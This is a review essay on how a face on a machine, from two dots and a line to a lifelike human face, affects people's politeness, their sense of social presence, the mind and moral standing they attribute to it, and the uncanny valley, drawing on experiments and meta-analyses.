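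Both remaining results also have less interesting explanations. On the social presence questionnaire, people rated whether "the person" seemed conscious and alive, which is easier to agree with if the researchers have just said there is a person. The mutual awareness result came from comparing text with a character that had a voice and a body and nodded, so it can't be attributed to the face. People also had to listen to the character's questions, while the written ones stayed on the screen.

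The two experiments used the same five-item social presence scale, but only the 2012 experiment detected an effect of participants believing that their partner was human. That belief raised the average score by about 0.68 standard deviations. The earlier experiment had about an 87% chance of detecting an effect that large, so the true effect is probably smaller or depends on something that differed between the experiments.

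In the 2012 experiment, neither the character nor people's belief that they were dealing with a human affected how much they said, how often they stumbled over words, or how intimate their answers were. This fits the prediction that people treat humans and programs alike, but it would also happen if they weren't responding socially to either. Distinguishing these explanations would have required a third group that answered the same questions into a voice recorder.

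Appel and colleagues describe other experiments in which belief did change behaviour. In one, participants heard the same recorded speech from a supposed human interviewer or a supposed computer. They smiled more and filled more silences with the supposed human, although they rated both about equally. In another, people did worse on an unfamiliar task in front of two figures they thought were controlled by humans, but not in front of two they thought were programs. This impairment is one of the effects of social facilitation, and it is hard to explain if people respond only to cues.

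In a study that Nass co-wrote, people responded socially to a computer that made jokes, but more strongly if they thought the jokes came from a human. He and his colleagues concluded that being social is a matter of degree. The claim that people ignore what they know about a machine is therefore too strong, even on the CASA programme's own evidence.

Only a few of these studies used anything like a minimal face. In an experiment by Nowak and Biocca, participants saw a realistic picture, abstract eyes and a mouth, or no picture, and believed their partner was either a human or a computer. This belief had no effect on social presence.

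In *Effect of Social Actors Perceived Agency on Social Presence in Computer-Mediated Communication*, Poinsot, Gorisse and colleagues (2022) had participants play an online picture-recognition game against a program, which the researchers described as either a computer or another player. Some participants could exchange emoticons, which are minimal faces, with the opponent between rounds.

Emoticons raised three dimensions of social presence whether people believed they were playing a computer or a human. When people believed they were playing a computer, emoticons also raised co-presence, the sense of not being alone, to a higher level than with a supposed human. The threshold model would suggest the reverse. Perhaps people expect little from a computer and are pleasantly surprised by a smile, but expect more than a few emoticons from another person.

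The experiment doesn't establish that the faces were responsible, though, because only the participants with emoticons could communicate. One of the three dimensions was about understanding the opponent's feelings, which an emoticon conveys directly. A comparison group that exchanged the words "happy" and "annoyed" could have shown what the faces added.

The two meta-analyses of agents and avatars, the first by Jesse Fox and colleagues (2015), suggest a compromise, since what people believed about the figure affected what they reported but not what they did. Habit could explain the behaviour, and what people know about the figure could affect how they describe the experience, although demand effects could also explain the reports. Either way, a designer could not assume that people who are polite to a face feel that someone is there.

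Poinsot and colleagues add that older experiments tended to find an effect of belief and newer ones tended not to. Oh and colleagues had suggested that people came to expect more of computer-controlled characters as technology improved. If so, the answer to whether people treat programs like humans will keep changing.

### Whether the effects wear off

Heyselaar, who could not replicate the politeness experiment on desktop computers, argued that CASA effects fade as people get used to a technology.

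Gambino and colleagues had already suggested experience with computers as a reason. In the United States, the share of households with a computer rose from under 40% in 1997 to over 80% in 2016. The researchers argue that people with this much experience have learned separate scripts for machines, which they follow as mindlessly as they once followed the scripts for people. Someone who barks a two-word command at a smart speaker may be acting from habit, without having stopped to think that it is a machine.

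A decline in social responses would therefore not show that people have become more thoughtful. Experience also doesn't always reduce these responses. Lombard and Xu cite a 2004 study in which people who had used computers more were more pleased by a computer's flattery and judged the computer more favourably. However, people who have spent more time with computers may just like computers more.

Alternatively, there may never have been much of an effect to fade. The original politeness experiment compared two groups of ten people, and with groups that small, a difference usually has to be at least about 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant. A modest effect would reach that size only if chance exaggerated it, so if the experiment detected a modest effect, it overestimated it.

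Heyselaar cautions that people may now assume all computers share data and so be polite to any of them, a possibility that deserves more attention. Both averages in the replication (5.7) were close to the polite score in the original (5.6) and well above the blunter one (4.5). This is only weak evidence for the idea, because different people rating different computers two decades apart may not use the scale in the same way. Researchers could test it by having some participants write their ratings on paper and put them in a sealed box.

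The politeness effect has also appeared with an agent with a face. Appel and colleagues describe an experiment in which people rated MAX, an animated character, more highly when MAX asked for the rating than when they filled in a paper questionnaire. This fits Heyselaar's argument, since animated characters were newer than desktop computers, but MAX's face might also have contributed to the effect. Comparing MAX with a faceless version would have shown whether it did.

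Newer research suggests that social responses can wear off much faster than Heyselaar's comparison across decades implies. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) mentions a decline in politeness towards AI within a single interaction. This could happen if people begin with the script for a person and switch to one for machines after a few replies. But people may tire of a machine that follows fixed rules, as the computers in the classic experiments did, and keep responding socially to one that adapts to them.

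Researchers could distinguish between the explanations for a minimal face by giving some households a talking device with two dots and a line, giving others the same device without them, and logging for ten weeks how often people greet or thank it. If the face sets off an evolved response, the difference between the two groups should last. If people learn a script for the device, the difference should shrink as they get used to it. Under Epley and colleagues' theory, the difference should last longest among lonely owners. If people are playing along with a character, they should lose interest when the device runs out of new things to say and regain it if an update adds more.

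## Whether a face leads people to attribute life, mind and moral standing

A person can thank a talking device that has a face made of two dots and a line without believing that it is alive, has a mind or can be wronged. People can also hold one of these beliefs without the others. Most people think a cactus is alive but has no mind, and a driver may say that a navigation app plans routes but not feel guilty about deleting it. A face could therefore change one of these beliefs without changing the others.

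### Thinking and feeling

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, analysed 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters, two at a time. The characters included a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and Kismet, the mechanical-looking robot with large eyes. Each survey asked one question, such as which of the two was more able to feel pain. Eighteen of the questions were about mental capacities, and the answers fell into two groups:

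- Experience covers 11 capacities to feel, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness.
- Agency covers seven capacities to think and act, including self-control, memory, planning and communication.

People can credit a character with either agency or experience and hardly any of the other. They thought God had a lot of agency but little experience. They gave the robot Kismet moderate agency, more than a baby or a dog, but very little experience. Broadbent, Kumar and colleagues (2013) point out in *Robots with Display Screens* that the dead woman's ratings were the most similar to Kismet's.

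The surveys also asked which character it would be more painful to harm, and the answers correlated strongly with experience (0.85) and weakly with agency (0.26). Answers about which character would deserve more punishment for causing a death correlated strongly with agency (0.82) and weakly with experience (0.22). Gray and Wegner (2009) give the example that people hold an adult more responsible than a child but see the child as more vulnerable to harm. If a face made a device seem able to plan, its owner might blame it for mistakes, but would have more reason to avoid hurting it if the face made it seem able to feel.

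These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 13 characters. The correlation between agency and reluctance to harm could plausibly be anywhere from −0.34 to 0.71, so agency may matter too. The wish to save a character from destruction was related to both dimensions. Kismet was the only robot, so the surveys can't show what its face contributed.

### Where a face starts to look alive

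Looser and Wheatley (2010), in *The Tipping Point of Animacy*, used software to blend 20 faces of dolls and statues with photographs of similar-looking people. Sixty students rated how alive each blend looked. A face became as likely to look alive as not when it was 64% human, rather than the 50% expected if ratings had followed the proportions of the blend. When the students scrolled through the blends in small steps and picked the first face that looked alive, it was 67% human on average.

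Two months later, 25 of the students judged whether the same faces could plan, feel pain and had a mind. All three judgements changed at about the same point as the judgement of life. Agency and experience, which people distinguish when they compare God with a baby, therefore changed together here. Perhaps the students were deciding whether each picture showed a person and basing their other answers on that.

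The change was also fairly abrupt. Another 25 people saw pairs of blends whose human share differed by 18 percentage points, and said whether the two were the same. They noticed the difference best when the two faces fell on either side of the tipping point. Their sensitivity was 0.78 for these pairs, 0.43 for two clearly human faces and 0.27 for two dolls, where 0 means guessing.

To find out which features mattered, Looser and Wheatley showed 27 people only an eye, a mouth, a nose or a patch of skin from each face. The eye was the most informative feature, and its ratings explained 75.3% of the variance in ratings of the whole face. Ratings of the mouth had a correlation of 0.81 with ratings of the whole face, so the mouth by itself would have explained about 66% (0.81²). It added only 5.2% to what the eye explained because the two overlapped heavily. Even the eye was not enough by itself,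 since no single feature was rated more than 68% of the way to "definitely alive", even when it came from an unaltered photograph.

A face drawn as two dots and a line falls outside this scale, which covers only blends of a doll and a person. But the less realistic the doll was, the more of the human photograph the blend needed before people saw it as alive. A drawing with no detail in its eyes would presumably not look alive to anyone. Looser and Wheatley similarly say that two dots and a line may be enough to depict a face, but that depicting life in it is much harder.

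### The brain's later response

Wheatley, Weinberg and colleagues (2011), in *Mind Perception*, recorded EEG from 19 students who looked at 20 human faces, 20 doll faces and 20 clocks, one second at a time. They measured the early response at the top of the head, where faces produce a counterpart of the N170, and the later response nearer the forehead. Only the differences between responses to the pictures matter, since the absolute values depend on the equipment setup.

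| Time after the picture appeared | Human faces | Doll faces | Clocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 to 200 milliseconds | −0.51 µV | −0.59 µV | −4.33 µV |
| 400 milliseconds to 1 second | −0.44 µV | −2.76 µV | −2.57 µV |

Dolls at first produced almost the same response as people, but within half a second the response was the same as for clocks. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the brain first detects anything shaped like a face, then assesses whether the face belongs to something with a mind. This would explain why people notice a doll's face immediately but do not wonder what the doll is thinking.

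The researchers acknowledge that the later response may have nothing to do with minds, since people may simply find human faces more interesting, familiar or rewarding to look at than dolls. The response might also reflect seeing something as alive rather than as having a mind, which they propose to test by comparing human hands with dolls' hands. The students only watched the pictures, and nobody asked them whether they thought any face had a mind.

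The early response may be more selective than these results suggest. *The Impact of Face Inversion on Animacy Categorization* (2017) reports that it is somewhat sensitive to whether a face is real. *Robot faces elicit responses intermediate to human faces and objects* (2021) found that computer-generated human faces produced a response like that to real faces, while the response to robot faces was between those to human faces and objects. The later response may matter more outside the laboratory. *Real-life relevant face perception is not captured by the N170* (2023) compared flat pictures with virtual reality. In virtual reality, the N170 distinguished faces from other things less well, and later activity did more to distinguish them.

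### Social responses to faces that don't look alive

A doll's face that is 60% human still tends to look lifeless, and a minimal face is much less human than that. Yet three dots in a face-like pattern made men more generous in Rigdon's experiment, and people acknowledged a motionless robot head about twice as often as a speaker. These results suggest that people can respond socially to a face without seeing life in it.

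One solution is that judging life and responding socially are different tasks. Looser and Wheatley asked students to examine a face and decide whether it was alive, and for a doll the right answer is no. Someone who answers "okay" to a robot head isn't deciding whether it is alive. They may be reacting to first detecting a face, following a habit or playing along with a character. Theriault and Young (2014) describe the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for understanding a thing by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. A driver can take this stance towards a car that has "a mind of its own" while knowing that minds may require a brain.

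A device can also seem alive because of what it does. *Perceiving animacy from kinematics* reviews research showing that people quickly and automatically see life and intentions in plain geometric shapes that move in certain ways. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026) suggests that a conversational agent's voice and style of dialogue can have a similar effect. A speaker with a drawn face might therefore seem alive only while it talks. Researchers could test this by asking people how alive the same face seems before, during and after a conversation.

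The puzzle may also be smaller than it looks, since the evidence for both Rigdon's effect and the extra acknowledgements is weak.

### One robot with three screens

People may attribute a little more mind to a machine with a face even if they would never call it alive. Broadbent's team tested this at the University of Auckland with a wheeled robot that took people's blood pressure. Thirty people met it three times, in random order. Each time it came into the room, explained how to put on the cuff, announced the result and left. Only its screen changed:

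- In one version, the screen displayed the words "healthcare robot".
- In another, it displayed a three-dimensional human-like face, made from a photograph of a student.
- In the third, the same face had silver skin and blank holes for eyes.

After each visit, participants rated from 1 to 7 how capable the robot was of six things. Three of these, including thinking and communicating, measured agency. The others were pleasure, pain and consciousness, which measured experience. Participants also rated how alive the robot seemed, from 0 to 100. The average was 20 with no face, 31 with the silver face and 41 with the human-like face. These are the *p* values for each pair of screens, corrected for the number of comparisons:

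| Rating | No face and silver face | No face and human-like face | Silver face and human-like face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0.049 | below 0.001 | 0.259 |
| Experience | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.072 |
| Seeming alive | 0.057 | below 0.001 | 0.055 |

Each face raised ratings of both agency and experience compared with no face, although the silver face only just did so for agency. The two faces did not differ significantly on either rating, but the experiment could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, the smallest it had an 80% chance of detecting with 30 people and this correction. The human-like face also had higher average ratings for experience and for seeming alive, and both comparisons came close to significance.

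These results suggest that a face can lead people to attribute more mind to a machine without making it seem alive, since even the human-like version scored below the middle of the aliveness scale. However, the silver face was far from minimal, with the same detailed shape as the human-like one and lips that moved in time with the robot's speech. Its lack of eyes makes the result more surprising, because Looser and Wheatley's participants relied heavily on eyes, but the moving lips may have compensated.

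Participants also knew the study was about which robot they preferred, and only the screen changed between visits, so demand effects may have raised the ratings of the versions with faces.

In an experiment by Gray and Wegner that Broadbent and colleagues describe, people watched a video of Kaspar, a humanoid robot, filmed from the front or from behind. Those who saw its face thought it more capable of experience, but not of agency. This fits the idea that faces suggest feelings in particular. But a view from behind hides more than the face, and in the blood pressure experiment the face raised ratings of both experience and agency.

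People's preferences among the versions of the robot did not simply match how much mind they attributed to each. Eighteen people preferred the human-like face, nine preferred no face, and three preferred the silver face. One participant found the robot without a face "in some ways more honest", because it was clear that there was no person inside.

### From mind to moral concern

If faces make machines seem more able to feel, people should be less willing to harm machines that have them. Sari Nijssen, Markus Paulus and colleagues asked people whether they would sacrifice one individual to save a group of injured humans. The individual was a human, a humanoid robot or an obviously mechanical robot, according to *Robot saved, people take the hit* (2019), an announcement from Paulus's university, LMU Munich. Participants were less willing to sacrifice a robot the more human it seemed, and some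 would have let the injured people come to harm instead.

Stories about the robots, as well as their looks, contributed to this effect. According to *Caring About Robots* (2019), a blog post about the research, the first experiment found that a humanlike appearance and a short story giving the robot human attributes each made people more reluctant to sacrifice it. The second experiment compared stories about a robot's feelings with stories about its ability to act on its own initiative. The stories about feelings had the larger effect, as the surveys by Gray and colleagues would predict.

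Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, compared appearance with ten other features. Each of 1,163 people in the United States read 13 pairs of descriptions of artificial beings and chose which of the two it would be more wrong to harm. The descriptions varied at random, so the team could calculate how much each feature changed a being's chance of being chosen. These are some of the effects, in percentage points, compared with a being that lacked the feature:

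| Feature | Effect |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements to a great extent | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions to a great extent | 22.1 |
| Cooperates with humans to a great extent | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body | 15.9 |
| Communicates in human language to a great extent | 11.3 |
| Has a robot-like body | 6.6 |

A human-like body therefore mattered, but less than expressing emotions or making moral judgements. Ladak and colleagues doubt that the body had its effect by making the being seem to have a mind, because the descriptions already included other signs of one. They suggest that people may simply favour whatever looks like them. But each participant saw only seven of the 11 features, so about 40% of those who read about bodies would not have read about emotional expression. They could have used the body to guess whether the being had feelings.

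The percentages also don't measure how much anyone cared, because a person who thought it fine to harm either being still had to choose one. Concern for machines is generally low to begin with. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) cites research in which people placed robots further from the centre of their moral concern than apple trees and murderers.

In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, a newer study using videos of real robots, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed 201 people a robot spider having its legs broken off, a two-legged robot being kicked over, or a humanoid robot being hit and taunted. Viewers reported more anger about the two-legged robot (4.19) and the humanoid (4.12) than about the spider (3.04). They also felt more guilt about the two-legged robot than about the spider. The team reports the same for the humanoid, but that difference is significant only at the looser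 10% level.

The two-legged robot had little facial expression, yet it provoked as much anger as the humanoid, which the team describes as having an expressive face. This is some reason to doubt that the face was decisive. But the robots were also attacked in different ways, and people might be angrier about a kick than about a dismantling that looks like an engineering test. One viewer of the spider video called it "excellent training" in coping with damage. People may also be angry at the attacker's character without believing that the robot suffered.

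People sometimes hesitate to harm machines that have no human-like face and, in their view, no feelings. *Why Care About Robots?* (Coeckelbergh, 2018) describes an experiment by Kate Darling in which people had to smash a hexbug, a small robotic toy insect. They hesitated longer if the toy had a name or a backstory. One of Yang's participants said that the spider had no feelings but still "made me feel a bit sad for some reason". *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) describes a game by Allen and Caviola in which participants could earn more by harming an AI that they did not think was sentient. That report calls the participants reluctant, though they harmed the AI in about 1.8 of three rounds on average. Many who held back thought that doing harm was "just wrong" or a sign of bad character.

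Children may also weigh looks differently from adults. *Adults, not children, prefer friendly looking robots* (2021) describes later research by Nijssen in which children shared more stickers with a robot if they thought it behaved like a human, while its appearance made little difference. The children had to give up stickers to share them, whereas Nijssen's adults and Ladak's participants only imagined what they would do or judged what was wrong.

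None of these experiments changed only a robot's face, so they can't show whether two dots and a line would protect a device from harm. Ladak and colleagues mention a study in which Christoph Bartneck's team found that people hesitated more to turn off an agreeable robot than a disagreeable one. Researchers could repeat it with one robot, drawing a face on it for half the participants, and time how long people take to reach for the switch. They could also ask participants whether the robot can feel, to test whether any hesitation depends on attributing a mind to it.

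### Whether a face is evidence of a mind

Attributing a mind to something doesn't give it one. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) note that people can disagree widely about whether an entity has a mind, and that their perceptions can conflict with biological evidence. Broadbent's robot ran the same programs whichever screen it had, so the faces could not have made it more able to feel pain.

A face could still be a clue to a mind, if things with minds were more likely to have one. Bayes' rule gives the strength of the clue:

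odds of a mind, given a face = odds of a mind before seeing the face × *P*(face | mind) / *P*(face | no mind)

Here *P*(face | mind) is the probability that something with a mind has a face, and *P*(face | no mind) is the probability that something without a mind has one. In nature, the first is much larger than the second. Eyes and a mouth usually belong to an animal with a brain, while rocks and trees only occasionally appear to have a face. Someone who sees a face in the undergrowth therefore has good evidence that a creature is there.

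For manufactured devices, the ratio may be close to one, because a designer can print the same face on a toaster or an advanced robot. Suppose a device has a 1% chance of having a mind, and 40% of devices with minds and 40% of those without have faces. Seeing a face then leaves the chance at 1%. If designers instead gave faces to 60% of devices with minds and 40% of those without, seeing a face would raise the chance to only about 1.5%. Evidence about how the device works could change the chance far more.

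Coeckelbergh argues that ethics is relational and objects to deciding an entity's moral standing from a detached list of its properties. On this view, appearance and language shape moral reasoning, and people should be less certain about who or what has moral standing. This plausibly describes how people come to care about machines. But if appearance helped to settle what people owe a machine, the blood pressure robot would have deserved more consideration on the visits when it had a face.

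Ladak and colleagues describe a proposal by the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza that AI systems should evoke reactions that match their true moral status. If manufacturers gave faces only to machines that could suffer, a face would become good evidence of a mind. But manufacturers can profit from putting an appealing face on a machine that feels nothing, and its owner might then make sacrifices for it that benefit no one. People might also fail to notice that a program could suffer if it had no face or body.

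## How responses change as faces become more human-like

A manufacturer that puts a face on a machine still has to decide how human the face should look. Two dots and a line cost almost nothing, whereas a lifelike animated face takes a lot of work. If the aim is social presence, the work is worthwhile only if presence keeps increasing with human-likeness. It might follow any of three curves:

- A step: presence jumps when people first recognise a face, then stays the same however human the face becomes.
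- A steady rise: every increase in human-likeness adds some presence.
- A peak: presence rises at first, then falls once the face becomes too human-like.

These invented scores on a seven-point scale give an example of each curve:

| Face on the device | Step | Steady rise | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Two dots and a line | 4.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Cartoon | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
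| Realistic human | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Comparing only the first and last devices would not show which curve was right, because the difference is one point on every curve. Comparing the cartoon with the realistic face would tell researchers more, because the score would stay the same on the step, go up by 0.3 on the steady rise and go down by 0.6 on the peak. But two faces can also score about the same because they lie on opposite sides of a peak, like the two dots and a line (3.9) and the realistic face (4.0). To tell the curves apart, researchers need several faces and a version with no face.

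Even when researchers can rank faces by how human-like they look, they don't know how far apart the faces are on that scale. A cartoon might be halfway between a drawing and a person, or much nearer to one of them. Assuming different distances could turn a curve that levels off into a straight line, but it couldn't turn a fall in social presence into a rise, as long as the faces are in the right order. Whether presence rises or falls from one face to the next is therefore stronger evidence than the exact shape of the curve.

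### Three experiments that disagree

Nowak and Biocca (2003) compared virtual partners with a woman's face, with abstract eyes and a mouth, and with no face. They had 134 students enter a virtual meeting room on a computer screen to get to know a possible partner for an online scavenger hunt. Every student heard the same recording of a woman reading a script. According to Oh and colleagues, students felt more presence with the abstract face than with the human-like face or no face. This result is consistent with a peak and hard to reconcile with a step or a steady rise.

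But Nowak's (2000) dissertation, *The Influence of Anthropomorphism on Mental Models of Agents and Avatars*, reports the opposite for what appears to be the same experiment, with the same design and number of students. In the dissertation, the partner seemed more present, likeable and credible with the human-like face or no face than with the abstract one. The two accounts may use different presence questions, or someone may have read a scale in the wrong direction, but these are guesses. If the dissertation is right, the abstract face was worse than no face, which fits none of the three curves. The comparison between a face and no face is also flawed, because only the students who would see a partner's face had first chosen a face to represent themselves.

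By 2018, Google Scholar had counted 576 citations of the 2003 article. Until someone explains the contradiction, it is poor evidence for a peak.

In Gong (2008), 168 people discussed with an on-screen agent how to respond to a series of dilemmas. The agent's appearance had low, medium or high human-likeness, or was that of a real human. Oh and colleagues report that social presence increased with human-likeness. If presence depended only on whether people recognised a face, and they recognised one at every level, it would not have increased. The result also counts against a peak in presence, at least one followed by a large fall before the real human. But no agent lacked a face, so the experiment can't show how much presence the least human-like face added.

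Perugia, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Goal Matter?*, found no clear effect in either direction. They used Furhat, the robot head with a projected face. Forty-five people watched it make expressions of six emotions, such as happiness and anger, and tried to identify them. Each expression lasted five seconds, without speech or head movements. A third of the participants saw a face with lips and eyebrows that looked drawn, a third saw a face made from pictures of a real person, and a third saw a blend of the two. Everyone saw their version on the real robot, in a video of the robot and as an animated character on a screen. These are the average ratings out of five:

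| Face | Human-likeness | Co-presence | Real robot | Animated character | Video of robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn features | 2.69 | 4.02 | 4.27 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Blend | 2.51 | 3.44 | 3.53 | 3.71 | 3.07 |
| Human-like | 3.11 | 3.94 | 4.04 | 3.79 | 4.00 |

The last three columns show co-presence for each way of displaying the face. Averaged over all three, the differences between the faces were not significant (*p* = 0.078). But with only 15 people per face, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two faces only if the difference was about one standard deviation or larger, so the result is weak evidence that human-likeness has no effect on co-presence.

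The effect of the face depended on whether people saw the robot on video or in person (*p* = 0.005). The video scored lower than the real robot with the drawn and blended faces, but not with the human-like face.

The pattern in the co-presence scores depends on how the three faces are ordered by human-likeness. The team designed the blend to fall between the drawn face and the human-like one, and in that order its low score looks like a dip. Participants, however, rated the blend as the least human-like. In the order of their ratings, co-presence goes from 3.44 for the blend to 4.02 for the drawn face and 3.94 for the human-like one, which looks more like a rise that levels off. The drawn face and the blend did not differ significantly in rated human-likeness, so the correct order is unknown.

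The drawn face's one clear advantage was that people who saw it identified more of the emotions correctly (83%, compared with 76% for the blend and 74% for the human-like face). A simple face may make up for some of its lack of detail by being easier to read.

Differences between the faces could explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. Nowak and Biocca's faces ranged from a few marks to a woman's face, and Gong's ranged up to a real human. Perugia's team projected three faces onto the same human-shaped mask, and their average ratings of human-likeness differed by only 0.6 points. A video of a real person scored one point above the most human-like of the three. Perugia's experiment could have missed a steady rise in responses because it tested such a narrow range. It also could not have detected a jump in responses between having no face and having one, because every version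 had a face.

The researchers also asked different questions. Gong used Short and colleagues' scale of opposite pairs, such as impersonal and personal. Someone might rate a picture of a real person as more personal than a cartoon even if they felt alone with both. In Nowak's dissertation, the questions about the partner covered whether she seemed interested and involved in the conversation, so a lifelike face that looked bored could have scored badly. Perugia's two co-presence items came closer to measuring the feeling of company, but the participants watched the robot without talking to it.

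### What the 2018 review counted

Oh and colleagues reviewed 233 findings from 152 studies of social presence. Nine of the findings in their table simply compare seeing a representation of the partner with seeing none. Presence was higher with the representation in six, not significantly different in one and lower in two. One of those two used a pointer on a screen, which is barely a figure.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that any figure is better than none, because in five of the six increases the partner was a human, such as the writer of an online review who had added a profile picture. Such a picture is some evidence that a real person wrote the review, but a picture of a chatbot can never be evidence of a real person. Only two of the nine comparisons involved a computer-controlled character. Presence increased in one and decreased in the other, where the effect also depended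 on how interactive the website was.

Of the table's seven findings on whether a more realistic or human-like appearance raises presence, three are increases, three show no significant difference, and one, from Nowak and Biocca, is a decrease. All three without a significant difference varied photographic realism, meaning how closely the figure resembles a photograph. This differs from human-likeness, since a photograph of a dog is realistic but not very human-like. Two of these three studies also had only 50 and 72 participants, compared with 126 to 196 in the studies that found increases, so they could more easily have missed a real effect.

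In another experiment in the table, Park and Sundar had 108 people deal with an online customer service agent. People felt more presence with an emoticon than with an ordinary picture or no image. This is some support for a peak, since an emoticon is a minimal face. Another possible explanation is that an emoticon can express a feeling about what someone has just said, which an ordinary portrait can't do.

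Overall, the counts slightly favour a step. Adding a first figure usually raised presence, while making the figure more realistic did so less than half the time. Yee and colleagues' 2007 meta-analysis similarly found a larger effect from adding a face than from making it behave more realistically. But counting results gives weak and strong experiments the same weight, and only two comparisons tested the effect of a first figure for machines.

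### The uncanny valley

The best-known argument against making machines look very human comes from the roboticist Masahiro Mori. In 1970, Mori suggested that people feel more affinity for a robot as it becomes more human-like, until it looks almost human. Affinity then drops sharply, and the robot seems cold and eerie. If the robot becomes indistinguishable from a person, affinity recovers. Researchers call this dip in affinity the uncanny valley.

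*A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables* (Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman, 2021) combined 247 results from 72 studies. On average, uncanny figures scored 1.01 standard deviations worse than the figures researchers compared them with (Hedges' *g*, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.22). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of an uncanny figure would be worse than a randomly chosen rating of a comparison figure about 76% of the time.

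This is a large effect, but it does not establish that social presence falls at the same point, because the studies mostly measured how eerie, likeable or threatening the figures seemed, not whether people felt they were with someone. The effect was largest (1.46) when researchers distorted the features of a face, for instance by changing its proportions, and smaller (0.94) when they gradually blended one picture into another. People may dislike a face with one eye too low because it looks injured, so their reaction is weak evidence about whether a cartoon is better than a realistic face.

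Not all studies find an uncanny valley. Diel and colleagues mention one in which affinity simply increased with human-likeness, which its researchers called an "uncanny slope". They also mention studies in which people responded no differently to lifelike robots than to humans.

A defender of the steady rise could also reply that eeriness is itself a social response, as Lombard and Xu argue about almost-human robots. Someone who wakes at night and thinks there is an intruder in the room feels little affinity but a strong sense that somebody is there. An eerie robot might likewise seem present but unwelcome, so affinity could fall while presence continued to rise.

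Whether the eeriness of almost-human figures shows that people feel a social presence depends on what causes it. One explanation that Diel and colleagues list is that such a figure violates people's expectations about how humans look and behave. To have those expectations, people must already be treating it a little like a human. But the eeriness might instead arise because people struggle to decide what the figure is, or because they evolved to avoid signs of disease. Neither of these explanations requires people to feel a social presence. Pictures of animals can also produce the effect, so it isn't specific to things that look human.

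Perugia's experiment shows that threat and presence can increase together, but don't always. The animated character seemed more threatening and more present than the video of the robot. The real robot seemed about as present as the animated character, but no more threatening than the video. Eeriness ratings alone would therefore be a poor guide to presence.

A minimal face should avoid the uncanny valley because it looks so little like a human face. It can still be unpleasant, and some people called the smart speaker's face of four lights "Creepy". That eeriness probably comes from the face's design and would not be a reason to make it more realistic.

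### When the face, voice and behaviour don't match

A realistic face may reduce presence because of what comes with it. Gong and Nass (2007), in *When a Talking-Face Computer Agent is Half-Human and Half-Humanoid*, tested this with faces and voices. An interviewer on a computer screen asked 80 students nine personal questions, such as what they felt most guilty about, and the students typed their answers. The interviewer had either a filmed actor's face or an obviously computer-generated one, and either the actor's voice or a synthetic one. These are the averages for men and women combined:

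| Face and voice | Words per answer | Trust (out of 7) | Seconds per rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human face, human voice | 17.7 | 4.96 | 4.2 |
| Human face, synthetic voice | 11.2 | 4.35 | 5.1 |
| Synthetic face, human voice | 9.0 | 4.30 | 5.1 |
| Synthetic face, synthetic voice | 11.3 | 4.96 | 4.2 |

Students trusted the fully synthetic interviewer as much as the fully human one. They trusted the two mixed interviewers less and took longer to rate them. Giving the synthetic face a human voice therefore made the interviewer more human-like but less trusted, so trust did not rise steadily with human-likeness.

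The length of the answers fits this account less well. Students wrote much more for the fully human interviewer than for the other three, but the difference between the two interviewers with a synthetic face could easily be due to chance. Women, but not men, also found the mismatched interviewers stranger and more disturbing than the matched ones. In a second experiment, also with 80 people, Gong and Nass again found that people took longer to judge mismatched interviewers and that women disliked them.

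In a 1996 study by Kiesler and colleagues, people judged a synthetic voice more negatively when it had a human face than when it had none. If the mismatch between face and voice was the reason, adding a face can worsen people's judgments even when the face is the most realistic part of the machine.

The same argument may not count against a drawn face on a device with a natural voice. The synthetic face in Gong and Nass's experiment was a detailed three-dimensional head that moved its lips in time with the words, so students may have expected it to have a particular kind of voice. A face made of two dots and a line may not create that expectation. People have long accepted cartoon animals with human voices, although Gong and Nass point out that actors usually alter their voices to suit the character.

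Faces can also create expectations about behaviour. Oh and colleagues describe an experiment by Garau and colleagues in which 48 people negotiated with a partner through avatars. A more realistic-looking avatar did not raise presence on average. It raised presence when the avatar's eye movements were also realistic, but lowered it when they were not. In a study of 146 people, Bailenson and colleagues also found more presence when looks and behaviour were equally realistic.

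A simple formula shows how such a mismatch could produce different curves from the same faces. Let *h* be how human-like a face looks and *r* be how realistically it behaves, both from 0 to 1. Suppose that:

presence = *b* × *h* − *c* × max(0, *h* − *r*)

The first term is the benefit of looking human. The second is a penalty for behaving less like a human than the face leads people to expect, and it is zero if the behaviour is at least as realistic as the face. If *c* is larger than *b*, presence rises until *h* equals *r* and then falls.

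With *b* = 2, *c* = 3 and fairly crude behaviour (*r* = 0.4), a simple face with *h* = 0.2 scores 0.4, a cartoon with *h* = 0.4 scores 0.8, and a lifelike face with *h* = 0.8 scores only 0.4. With better behaviour (*r* = 0.8), the lifelike face scores 1.6 and the other two scores don't change. An experimenter would therefore find that scores peak at the cartoon if the behaviour were crude, but rise steadily with *h* if it were better.

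Garau's result fits this pattern, but nobody has established that the formula is right, and a peak can't be located from only two levels of appearance. The formula also omits any benefit that realistic behaviour has by itself, which appears to be considerable. Of the 17 findings on behavioural realism in Oh and colleagues' table, 12 are increases in presence, three are no significant difference and two are mixed. The increases were most consistent when the character seemed aware of the other person, for example by looking at them or nodding at the right moment.

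The count of 12 overstates some of those increases. In one, from von der Pütten and colleagues, a nodding character changed only one of six measures of presence. Too much of a helpful cue can also have a negative effect, as when participants responded badly to a partner who held eye contact for too long.

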